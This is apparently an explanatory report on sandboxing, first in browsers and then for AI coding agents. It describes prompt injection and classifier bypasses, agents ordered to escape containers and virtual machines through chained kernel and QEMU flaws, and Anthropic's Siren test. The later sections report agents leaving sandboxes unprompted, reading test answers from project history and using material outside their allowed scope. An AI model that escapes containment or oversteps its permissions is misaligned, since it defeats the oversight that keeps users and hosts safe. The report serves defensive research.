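The compiler is the weak point. WebAssembly reaches the browser in a processor-neutral form, and the browser translates it into machine code on the user's computer. If the translation leaves out a check, a module may be able to reach memory outside its sandbox. That happened in 2021 in Cranelift, a compiler that several server companies used, when an error in how it handled certain numbers let a module reach memory before the start of its array. JavaScript engines have the same problem. They remove bounds checks that their analysis marks as unnecessary, and a mistake in the analysis produces unsafe code even if the engine is written in a safe language such as Rust.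 Researchers have since built separate checkers for compiled WebAssembly, which brings back a step that Native Client had from the start.

RLBox applies fault isolation to components within the browser. A Firefox renderer uses many third-party libraries to decode images, fonts and sound, and an error in any of them used to give an attacker control of the whole renderer. When Mozilla isolates a library this way, an attacker who exploits it must also get past the barrier around it to control the renderer, which adds a step at the start of an escape chain.

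Isolating the library's memory does not fully protect Firefox, because Firefox was written to trust the library's output. A hijacked image decoder could return a false width and cause Firefox to write past the end of its own memory. RLBox therefore marks every value that comes from the library as "tainted", and Firefox will not compile if its code uses a tainted value before checking it. This addresses the confused deputy problem at compile time, but it does not verify that the programmer's check is correct.

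RLBox's developers tested it on libraries for images, video, sound and compression, and reported modest, short-lived slowdowns with little effect on page loading. Mozilla began with a font library in 2020. It extended the method to several more in Firefox 95, at the end of 2021, by compiling each library to WebAssembly and then to machine code. The AI-assisted search of 2026 found at least one way out of RLBox, but an attacker who used it would still have been inside the renderer's sandbox.

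### A kernel with a proof

All these designs rely on a kernel to keep processes apart. Mainstream kernels contain millions of lines of code, while the seL4 kernel has about 10,000. It leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to ordinary processes. A process can use memory or send a message to another process only if it holds a capability to do so.

In 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing outside allotted memory or using memory after freeing it. The work took years and exposed more than a hundred defects in code the team had already tested. Later proofs showed that the specification enforces the limits set by capabilities and that the compiled program matches the C code on some processors.

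The proof assumes that the hardware and a small amount of hand-written assembly and start-up code behave as described. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate control. The proof applies to particular processors and configurations, and it has largely not covered versions that use several processor cores at once. The theorem about information flow does not cover timing, so Spectre and Lampson's covert channels remain possible. A proof about the kernel also cannot show that a system's designer gave the right capabilities to the right programs.

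DARPA, the American military research agency, tested seL4 in its HACMS programme between 2012 and 2017. A red team (hackers hired to attack the system) first showed it could take over the original software of a small drone and of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt the software. On Little Bird, they ran seL4 on the mission computer and confined an ordinary Linux system, which handled the camera, to its own partition.

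The red team had six weeks, the design documents and source code, and a starting position inside the Linux partition. The attackers could do anything they wanted inside the partition, including crash it, but they could not get out of it or interfere with the flight.

This is a much stronger test than the review of the DarpaBrowser, because the attackers were professionals who already had a foothold and had succeeded against the older version. But the test lasted only six weeks, and HACMS teams had also rewritten other software in safer languages, so the result was not due to the kernel alone. The system was also small and had a fixed job, so its designers could list in advance every message that one part needed to send to another, which browser makers cannot do.

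### What reached browsers

Major browsers commonly use parts of the capability idea, though none is a capability system. Chromium's *Compromised renderers* uses the word "capability" for the connections that the browser process gives to renderers, each of which is tied to one origin. Every major browser also supports WebAssembly's imports, and Firefox has RLBox.

Browser makers did not adopt the designs that would have required them to rebuild their browsers from scratch. E and CapDesk required new programs. Capsicum required much less new code, but Google's attempt to bring it to Linux never became part of the standard kernel, and most people use Windows, macOS or a phone. Caja limited web developers to a restricted form of JavaScript and did not keep up with the full language. The ideas that spread could be added to one interface or library at a time without changing the rest of the browser.

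Several of these systems have clean records mainly because they lacked attackers. Nobody could profit from breaking into CapDesk, and few people browse the web on FreeBSD. The designs that attracted sustained attention all failed at some point. Attackers and researchers usually found a flaw in an underlying component, such as a compiler or a memory chip, or a function that somebody had exposed by mistake. They rarely forged or guessed a capability.

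The two best results under attack are narrower. The red team started inside seL4's partition and did not get out. The AI models that searched Firefox for vulnerabilities repeatedly tried and failed to tamper with its frozen prototypes. In both cases, the defenders had completely removed the attacker's means of acting on a part of the system small enough to check.

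## How are code-executing agents contained, and where does the browser comparison break down?

The strictest products for AI coding agents confine a whole operating system, as engineers did on the Little Bird helicopter, but many agents run with weaker isolation.

In a coding agent, an ordinary program called the agent loop sends the user's request to the model. The model replies with a command, such as one that runs a project's tests. The loop runs the command and passes the output to the model, which chooses the next command. Unless restricted, these commands have all the rights of the user who started the agent, much like the code in a one-process browser.

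A harmful command can come from the model's own mistake or from an outsider. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of unusual instructions in a README, the introductory file of a software project. The model receives the user's request and the README as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow.

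Sandboxes do not fix that weakness. Rashidi (2026) points out in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that hijacking a model achieves nothing if the system around it blocks the action. But even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing limits its commands.

### Five kinds of boundary

| Boundary | What the agent's code can still reach | What must be free of flaws |
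|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, and every file the policy leaves open | The kernel and the policy |
| Container | The host's kernel, and whatever someone has mounted inside | The kernel, the container software and its configuration |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel, and a helper that opens files | The substitute kernel and the helper, with the host's kernel behind them |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel and a few imitation devices | The hypervisor, a small device emulator and the processor |
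| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel, many imitation devices and any shared folders | The hypervisor, a larger device emulator and the processor |

A process sandbox uses the same operating-system tools as a browser. On macOS the tool is Seatbelt, and on Linux it is often bubblewrap, which gives a command a restricted view of the files and the network. The limits cover every program the command starts. Nothing has to boot, so the sandbox adds almost no delay.

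A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 of Linux's several hundred system calls by default. Whoever sets up the container can restrict it much further by cutting off the network, making the files read-only and capping the memory. Anthropic rates containers' strength as "setup dependent". Containers are not inherently stronger than a process sandbox, because a kernel flaw defeats both. Their advantage is that the code starts without the user's files and can access only what someone mounts. The software that creates the container also has to be secure. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a component beneath many containers, that left the code inside with a file descriptor for a directory on the host. In a similar flaw, Firefox's browser process gave away a powerful handle.

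gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that carries out system calls itself. According to gVisor's documentation, it never passes a call through to the host, though it makes some calls of its own, and it cannot open files directly. For those it has to ask a separate process, the Gofer, which has slightly more rights. Chrome's renderers depend on the browser process in the same way. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has only limited access to the real kernel.

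The slowdown depends on what the program does. In Anthropic's figures, pure computation runs at full speed and simple system calls take about twice as long, but programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. This is a drawback for agents, since installing packages means handling thousands of small files.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel inside a virtual machine gains control of only that machine, because the processor helps keep it apart from the host. To get out, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates disks, network cards and other hardware. Brooker (2020), one of the engineers behind Amazon's Firecracker, says the traditional choice was between virtual machines, which are secure but have high overhead, and containers, which have less overhead but are less secure.

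Firecracker was an attempt to avoid that choice by emulating very little hardware. Each Firecracker microVM has a network device, a storage device and a keyboard with one button, which resets the machine. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds. The engineers wrote Firecracker in Rust, starting from a branch of an existing program, crosvm, and removing more than half the code. *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that Firecracker has 96 percent fewer lines of code than QEMU, a widely used emulator.

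A full virtual machine can run a complete desktop system, but it needs more emulated hardware, which adds attack surface without adding protection. Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor. VMScape showed that the processor can leak data between a virtual machine and its host even when the software is sound.

The table's order rests mostly on reasoning about how much code an attacker can reach. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agent execution and found that researchers test isolation designs and fine-grained permission systems against attackers, but almost never compare the two on a shared benchmark.

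### What may leave, and with whose password

Even a perfect virtual machine does not protect a secret that the agent can read and send to a stranger. Egress control limits what can leave the sandbox over the network. In the strict version that Anthropic recommends, the sandbox has no network connection, only a channel to a proxy outside. The proxy forwards requests to hosts on an approved list and drops the rest. A program that does not use the proxy cannot connect.

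The check's reliability depends on what the proxy can inspect. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's process sandbox relies on the host name supplied by the program inside and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Chrome's browser process similarly once relied on renderers to identify their own site. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but programs will accept its connections only if someone installs a certificate inside the sandbox.

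The proxy can also hold the agent's passwords and access keys. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds it on the way out. Docker Sandboxes, which run agents in microVMs, work this way (Bisi, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Kits*). In a sandbox sold by the software company Deno, the code gets a placeholder instead of the key. The proxy swaps in the real key only when the request goes to the host the user registered for that key (Willison, 2026). LeakLess protects secrets from side channels in much the same way. An agent that never holds a key can't leak it, though it can still use the key for anything the proxy allows.

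### Where the agent loop runs

The agent loop can run inside or outside the sandbox. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released tools that keep the agent outside and send every command into a sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. He built three versions of the sandbox, using WebAssembly, Apple's containers and QEMU, and the same agents can work with any of them. Docker Sandboxes instead run the agent inside the sandbox along with its commands.

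If the agent's loop runs inside the sandbox, a hijacked agent has no outside component it can trick into running a command unsandboxed. A loop that runs outside may be able to run such commands, and a prompt injection or a user's careless click may cause it to do so. It also passes the model output from the sandbox, where hostile code may be running. Chrome's browser process also has to read messages from renderers it cannot trust, but those messages have a fixed structure, whereas a command's output can be any text.

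Anthropic first ran the agent loop of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, where no outside component could grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the loop outside so that Claude could still answer and help find the fault, but kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits that code's access to files and the network.

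### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, sets out how the company contains three products for three kinds of user.

| Product | Boundary around the code | What a hijacked agent could damage |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | gVisor on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session | The session's own files |
| Claude Code, for programmers | An optional process sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder |
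| Claude Cowork, for office workers | A full virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares, and any services the user connects |

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic concluded that people pay less attention the more prompts they see, and that the prompts might be reducing the oversight they were meant to provide.

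The 93 percent does not prove this by itself, because most requests may deserve approval. OpenAI has a comparable figure for Codex, its coding agent, from an AI reviewer whose approvals can't be explained by boredom. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within the company. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without any review. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. By that reviewer's standard, a person who clicked "approve" every time would have been right 99 percent of the time, so the difficulty for a human reviewer is finding the one bad request in a hundred.

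A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts rather than relying on people to review each one more carefully. Anthropic's sandbox lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks network access until someone allows it, and prompts fell by 84 percent. Experienced users were already approving actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often when it went off course. Interrupting works only if they notice the problem, which gets harder as the commands do more.

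Office workers can't reasonably judge shell code, so Cowork does not rely on them to do so. Its virtual machine can access only the folders they choose, and they can make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Their passwords stay in the host's store, while the virtual machine gets a limited token for the session, which Anthropic can cancel separately. Two of the product's six isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still hold if an agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

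A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly than a process sandbox does, but it also makes the agent harder to monitor. Many companies run software that checks each computer for signs of a break-in. This software can detect an agent's commands in a process sandbox, because they run as ordinary processes on the host. It cannot detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears from outside as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but admits that this is not live monitoring.

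Cowork also runs some programs outside its boundary. Anthropic moved local MCP servers, which connect the agent to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, they broke when the machine changed, and some had to work with databases on the host. Chrome ran plug-ins outside its sandbox in 2008 for similar reasons. Anthropic treats the MCP servers like any other software a user installs, and lets administrators decide which to allow.

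### Codex and Cursor

In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox mode sets what a command can do, and a separate approval policy sets when the agent has to ask for permission. By default, a local command can read files almost anywhere, write only in the project folder and temporary directories, and not use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The cloud version starts with a setup phase that can use the network and secret keys to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the keys, and the agent works offline unless the user allows network access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how, by November 2026, Codex enforced file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

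Codex was harder to sandbox on Windows than on other operating systems, for reasons closely related to browsers. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* reviews Microsoft's existing tools. AppContainer, Windows' built-in sandbox, suits programs that know in advance what they will need, but Codex runs shells, package managers, build tools and "whatever other binaries the agent decides it needs". A throwaway virtual machine offered strong isolation, but the agent had to work on the user's real project and with their real tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature.

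Integrity levels, which help confine Chrome's renderers, were no better suited to Codex. To write to a project while running at low integrity, Codex would have had to mark the project as low integrity too. Every other low-integrity program on the computer could then have written there. A renderer avoids this problem because it doesn't need to write to the user's files.

Like Chrome, Wiesen's team settled on restricted tokens, but in a form that adds a second check only when a program writes. Programs can still read almost anything the user can. For the network, a first prototype changed the settings that ordinary tools consult, so that their requests failed. A program could ignore those settings, and Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The final design runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks one of those accounts from the network. Setup requires administrator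 rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made similar choices. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* describes why Cursor rejected two alternatives on macOS: virtual machines start slowly and use too much memory, and containers run only Linux programs. Cursor instead uses Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses. On Linux, it uses Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files, and a filter on system calls. On Windows, it runs the Linux sandbox in Microsoft's Linux subsystem because most of the native tools "are tailored to browsers". Sandboxed agents stop to ask 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. About a third of requests on the supported systems run in the sandbox.

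### How an agent differs from a web page

Chrome's developers could list everything a renderer needs and refuse the rest, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that may later install a package that doesn't exist yet. A renderer also receives connections that the browser process has already opened, whereas a shell command such as `cp` opens files by name. An agent's sandbox therefore has to permit broad classes of action, and on a programmer's laptop it commonly lets commands read most of the disk.

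If the limits are too tight, users remove them. Trębacz and colleagues report that people tired of Codex's prompts switch to its Full Access mode, which has no rules. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted access to files and constant requests for approval. Browser makers rarely face this problem, because a page works normally inside the sandbox and most users never learn it is there.

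The results of the work also have to leave the sandbox. When a user closes a browser tab, most of what the page did disappears, but a coding agent is meant to change files that other programs will later run. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, can automatically run small programs called hooks from its own folder, with the user's full rights. Codex therefore makes that folder read-only, and Cursor blocks writes to the hooks. The code editor Zed does not even let its agent ask for permission to write there. But the user still has to receive the program they asked for, and will probably run it outside the sandbox. A virtual machine with a shared folder does not prevent this either.

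Browsers also have the advantage that the browser process can check every document's origin. A model's context, the text it is working from, can contain both a stranger's email and the owner's instructions, with no enforceable label to tell them apart. One possible fix is for a secondary agent to read the untrusted text and return a few structured facts, much as a Chrome renderer decodes a website's icon and returns only pixels. Anthropic mentions using a secondary agent this way, but warns that it backfires if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would have trusted the raw text.

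Whether a script is hostile depends on who wrote it or took it over, but an agent can work as intended for an hour and then read a sentence that makes it hostile. Chromium's developers assume the worst from the start, and several papers in Rashidi's survey recommend doing the same for agents by treating the model as an untrusted component. This works for files and networks, but less well for authority that the user wants the agent to have. Chrome can withhold every saved password from a renderer and the page still displays, but an assistant can't answer the mail without access to the mailbox. In that respect an agent is less like a renderer than like the browser process, which acts on the user's behalf and has to be trustworthy.

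Agents can also exceed their limits when no one is attacking them. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent.

Willison describes a benign case in which he asked Claude Fable 5, running in the web version of Claude Code, to test a new sandbox product. The agent was itself inside a Firecracker microVM, which could not start another virtual machine. So it wrote a workflow that ran the tests on GitHub's servers, where virtual machines were available, collected the logs and planned to delete the workflow at the end. Willison admired this. The agent did not break out of the microVM, but its permission to change code on GitHub also let it run code on another computer.

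Chrome kills a renderer that requests another site's data, without returning an explanation of the rule it broke. Cursor's developers found that their agent kept retrying a blocked command, so they changed the error messages to name the rule responsible and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more permission. The agents recovered much better afterwards. Explaining the block makes sense when an agent has run into it by accident but would be a strange way to treat a suspected intruder, and agent products have to use one set of rules for both.

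### What a small failure rate means

Besides setting boundaries, agent makers train models to resist prompt injection and use classifiers to catch bad commands. Both make harmful actions less likely but not impossible. Anthropic reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adjusted to earlier failures.

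If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 100 this gives

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 percent. The reported figure is lower, which is odd, since an attacker who learns should do better than one who merely repeats. Rounding could account for it. A true rate of 0.055 percent rounds to 0.1 and gives 5.4 percent after 100 attempts. Or the attempts may not be independent, because some targets resist everything while a few give way easily, so that repeated attempts on a resistant target are wasted.

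Under either explanation, the attacker gains by continuing. If every further hundred attempts had the same 5.5 percent chance of success, a thousand would have a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also make many attempts at once. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and each has a 0.1 percent chance of following it, about ten will follow it.

The best attacks can also succeed far more often than an average miss rate suggests. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces the user's approval with a classifier that misses about 17 percent of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80 percent of the time, according to Willison. In a few runs, the classifier let the harmful program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

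Lists of forbidden commands are also unreliable. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 such lists from public projects and found 69.0 to 98.6 percent of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Written instructions to the agent are weaker still. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* notes that they enforce nothing, because the agent can ignore them.

A sandbox boundary fails differently from a model's training. If the sandbox has no route to the network, every attempt to send a file out fails for the same reason, however persuasive the text that prompted it. If the boundary has a flaw, an attacker who finds it may succeed almost every time, on every computer with that version, until the maker repairs it. The repair closes that route for everyone, whereas further training of a model only changes how likely an attack is to succeed.

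Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Willison reports that by late August 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* still lists the sandbox as off until the user turns it on. Even when on, the sandbox covers only shell commands, and Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. By default, a sandboxed command can also read the files where programmers keep their access keys.

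## How well do containers and virtual machines hold when AI agents test them?

In 2026, researchers tested whether AI agents can escape their sandboxes and whether they will do so without being told to. In two tests, they told models to escape, first from containers and then from a virtual machine. In a third, they gave models ordinary work in sandboxes with deliberate security holes and recorded what the models did.

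### Containers with planted weaknesses

In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which a model tries to break out of a container. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains that evaluators rely on sandboxes to observe agents without real-world harm, so they need to know when a model can escape.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can break out of containers. In each task, the model runs in a container with a known weakness and must read a file that exists only outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. The model knows that its job is to escape but not which weakness the container has. It can run any command, and nobody monitors it or tries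 to stop it.

Eight of the tasks concern the software that runs containers, or mistakes in setting it up, such as giving a container control of Docker. Six concern the kernel, and the other four concern Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete it, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings.

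Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek made five attempts at each task. The large models usually escaped on the two easiest levels, which would take a professional less than half an hour. These levels include many of the setup mistakes programmers make in practice. At level 3, which included known flaws in container software and kernels, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Across all levels, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49 percent, compared with 18 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

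GPT-5.2 scored only 27 percent, although it was newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Unwillingness may also explain the low score. In their transcripts, GPT-5.2 gave up before using its full budget in 92 percent of its failures, and about 46 percent of its attempts contained language that looked like a refusal. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. Because a model that declines to escape gets the same score as one that can't, the test partly measures willingness as well as ability.

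Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models and had to revise the paper. The table lists the failures they reported. The success rates are based on the assumption that each model made the planned 90 attempts.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox stopped responding | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
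| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failures, it crashed the sandbox while trying to escape. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in practice it would end the agent's work and attract attention. That is reasonable, but Mythos Preview never failed simply because it couldn't exploit a planted weakness.

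Some of the improvement came from letting the newer models use more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. They could use 100 million per attempt, 40 times as many as the first group. In the original tests, each tenfold increase in tokens had added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Many attempts in those tests cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to make a lot of them.

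Marchand and colleagues planted every weakness and chose ones with known exploits, so their results don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a patched and carefully configured container. They also left out hypervisor escapes and leaks through the hardware.

Careful configuration is hard, though, even for specialists. While the benchmark's developers were building their test of configuration mistakes, models found four escape routes that nobody had planned. Some used default login details that the developers had left in the surrounding virtual machine, and another used a flaw in a kernel prepared for a different task. The developers then closed these routes.

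Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove any privileges the program doesn't need.

### A virtual machine on one developer's computer

In August 2026 an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits tested that minimum. The company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how the engineer asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, to escape from the kind of virtual machine the engineer would normally use for sandboxing. QEMU emulated the machine's devices, and KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, acted as the hypervisor. To succeed, the agent had to read a file on the host.

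Each time the agent succeeded, the engineer made the host harder to attack. The engineer also ran the agent against Firecracker, a microVM that emulates very few devices.

| Host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 Linux with an out-of-date kernel | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | The host froze |
| Debian 12 with all its updates | Two flaws in a networking library, missing from Debian's fixes | Escape |
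| The same, with QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source | Four flaws, three of them zero-days | Escape |
| A host running Firecracker | Kernel flaws already fixed in newer versions of Linux | The host froze, with no escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes from the QEMU machine, but the agent completed only two. In the first round, the agent wrote an exploit for a flaw with no public exploit, but running it froze the computer before the agent could read the file. The engineer has no doubt the exploit would have worked after some revision.

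The flaws in the second round were in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. Its developers had fixed one of them without marking it as a security problem. The maintainers of Debian 12, an older release, copy security fixes into it individually, so they can easily miss an unlabelled one. The agent found this flaw and combined it with another that was publicly known.

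The third escape took about 12 hours. The agent abandoned several approaches, read source code and research papers, and then combined two flaws in KVM with one in QEMU and one in libslirp. The fix for one of the KVM flaws was again unlabelled and had not reached Debian. The engineer had rebuilt QEMU and libslirp but kept Debian's kernel, so even this host was not fully up to date. A current kernel would have broken this chain, though the agent might have found another flaw to use instead.

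The agent also found four flaws it did not use, and ordinary precautions had made two of them useless. An access-control system on the host protected the files that one would have exposed. The other was in graphics code that never ran because the engineer had started the virtual machine without a display.

The test used one model on one computer, and parts of the setup favoured the agent. The engineer had turned off the kernel's protections against hardware flaws such as Spectre. The agent noticed this and tried to read the host's memory through the processor, but the method was too unreliable, so the missing protections don't explain the escapes.

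A more important advantage was that the agent ran outside the virtual machine and logged in to it. The engineer chose this because they expected crashes. When the host froze, they restarted it by hand and the work continued. An agent running inside would have stopped when the machine did, and repeated crashes might have alerted the machine's owner. Running outside could also have helped the agent learn about the host, although the engineer reasoned that anyone could check the final exploit for cheating. Network access also helped the agent, since strict egress control would have kept it from downloading the code and papers it studied.

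The agent did not escape Firecracker, but it froze the host computer through flaws in the host's kernel. Firecracker relies on KVM, so that kernel remains a target, but it doesn't use QEMU or libslirp, which contained two of the four flaws in the final chain. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker a substantially harder target and thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but doesn't report how long the agent tried. Even the freeze would be serious for a cloud company, because it would stop every other customer's virtual machine on the same computer.

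### Are ordinary virtual machines still enough?

Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain a model with these skills because the machine exposes too much code. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, writing "It won't work" when he introduced the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

Critics replied that the agent had exploited particular mistakes that developers can fix, not a flaw in virtualisation itself. If the developers of QEMU and KVM use the same models to search their own code, they should eventually run out of flaws to find. Mozilla made this argument about Firefox in April. Some critics also considered libslirp an unfair test of QEMU, because it is an optional convenience and users who care about security can choose something else.

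Trail of Bits and its critics agree on more than the headlines suggest. Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker, which also uses virtual machines, and objects mainly to virtual machines with many features on systems that receive fixes slowly. It also reported the unfixed flaws it found, as the critics would want.

In the second round, however, the main problem was installing fixes rather than finding flaws. Developers had already fixed the unlabelled bug, but the fix had not reached the engineer's computer. Chrome also has a delay between a fix becoming public and being installed, but its developers are trying to shorten it. Debian's older releases change slowly on purpose, because many people want software that stays the same. Slow updates are much more dangerous when an agent can turn an obscure bug fix into an exploit within hours.

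Anyone running an agent today has to consider the flaws on today's computer, though the critics may be right about the long run. No update could have fixed three of the flaws found in the third round. Having fewer features helps against both known and unknown flaws, as the missing display did. Trail of Bits also suggests limiting how long an agent runs and giving it a fresh environment for each task. Time limits seem especially useful against an attack that takes 12 hours, though a faster model would need less time.

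The argument soon widened from virtual machines to sandboxes in general, after agents left test environments that were supposed to hold them. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes the post as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments.

### Will an agent leave if it can?

GPT 5.6-Cyber spent half a day breaking out because it was instructed to. Most agents are given other tasks, and the concern is that leaving the sandbox might make those tasks easier. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

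Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure how often this happens. It gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something useful just outside, as O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the test has 26 sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. In a typical scenario, an agent doing software maintenance could finish more easily with a password or file outside its sandbox. The instructions never give it permission to leave, but they may mention a deadline or the consequences of failure. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first, so nothing the agent does affects real systems.

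Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of behaviour: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is found there, and "misaligned use". The last is the most serious and means using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

The company tested six models without the safeguards that its products include. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Misaligned use was much more common in two earlier models, at 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Results were similar in a separate set of more than 1,800 scenarios, where Mythos 5 used outside material in 39 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 5.1 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

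O'Rahilly told WIRED that Anthropic had added training against this kind of rule-breaking and that this training "could be a driving factor" in the improvement, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). He also suggested that smarter models may do better partly because they reason through the temptation before acting.

Anthropic then changed the instructions and tools to see what affected the rate of reaching outside.

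| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | A change of at most 6 percentage points |
| Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly | 23 to 26 points lower in five of the six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | 7 to 33 points lower |
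| Naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules about its limits | 68 to 96 percent lower than before |

The wording of the task mattered far more than the pressure. A model given authority over "its machine" and told to look everywhere may treat the outside as part of the job, so models probably reached outside in some cases because they misunderstood the boundary. One of the six rules told the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not received. With the rules in place, the four newer models reached outside in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

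Anthropic also tested auto mode, the classifier that checks an agent's commands before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed cases of misaligned use, auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material in 96 to 100 percent of them. That miss rate of at most 4 percent is lower than the 17 percent Anthropic had given for actions that overstep a task, but the two figures come from different sets of actions. Anthropic had also used Siren to tune auto mode, which may have improved its score on this test.

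With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, models reached outside in at most 3.7 percent of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5, or about two of 1,700 scenarios.

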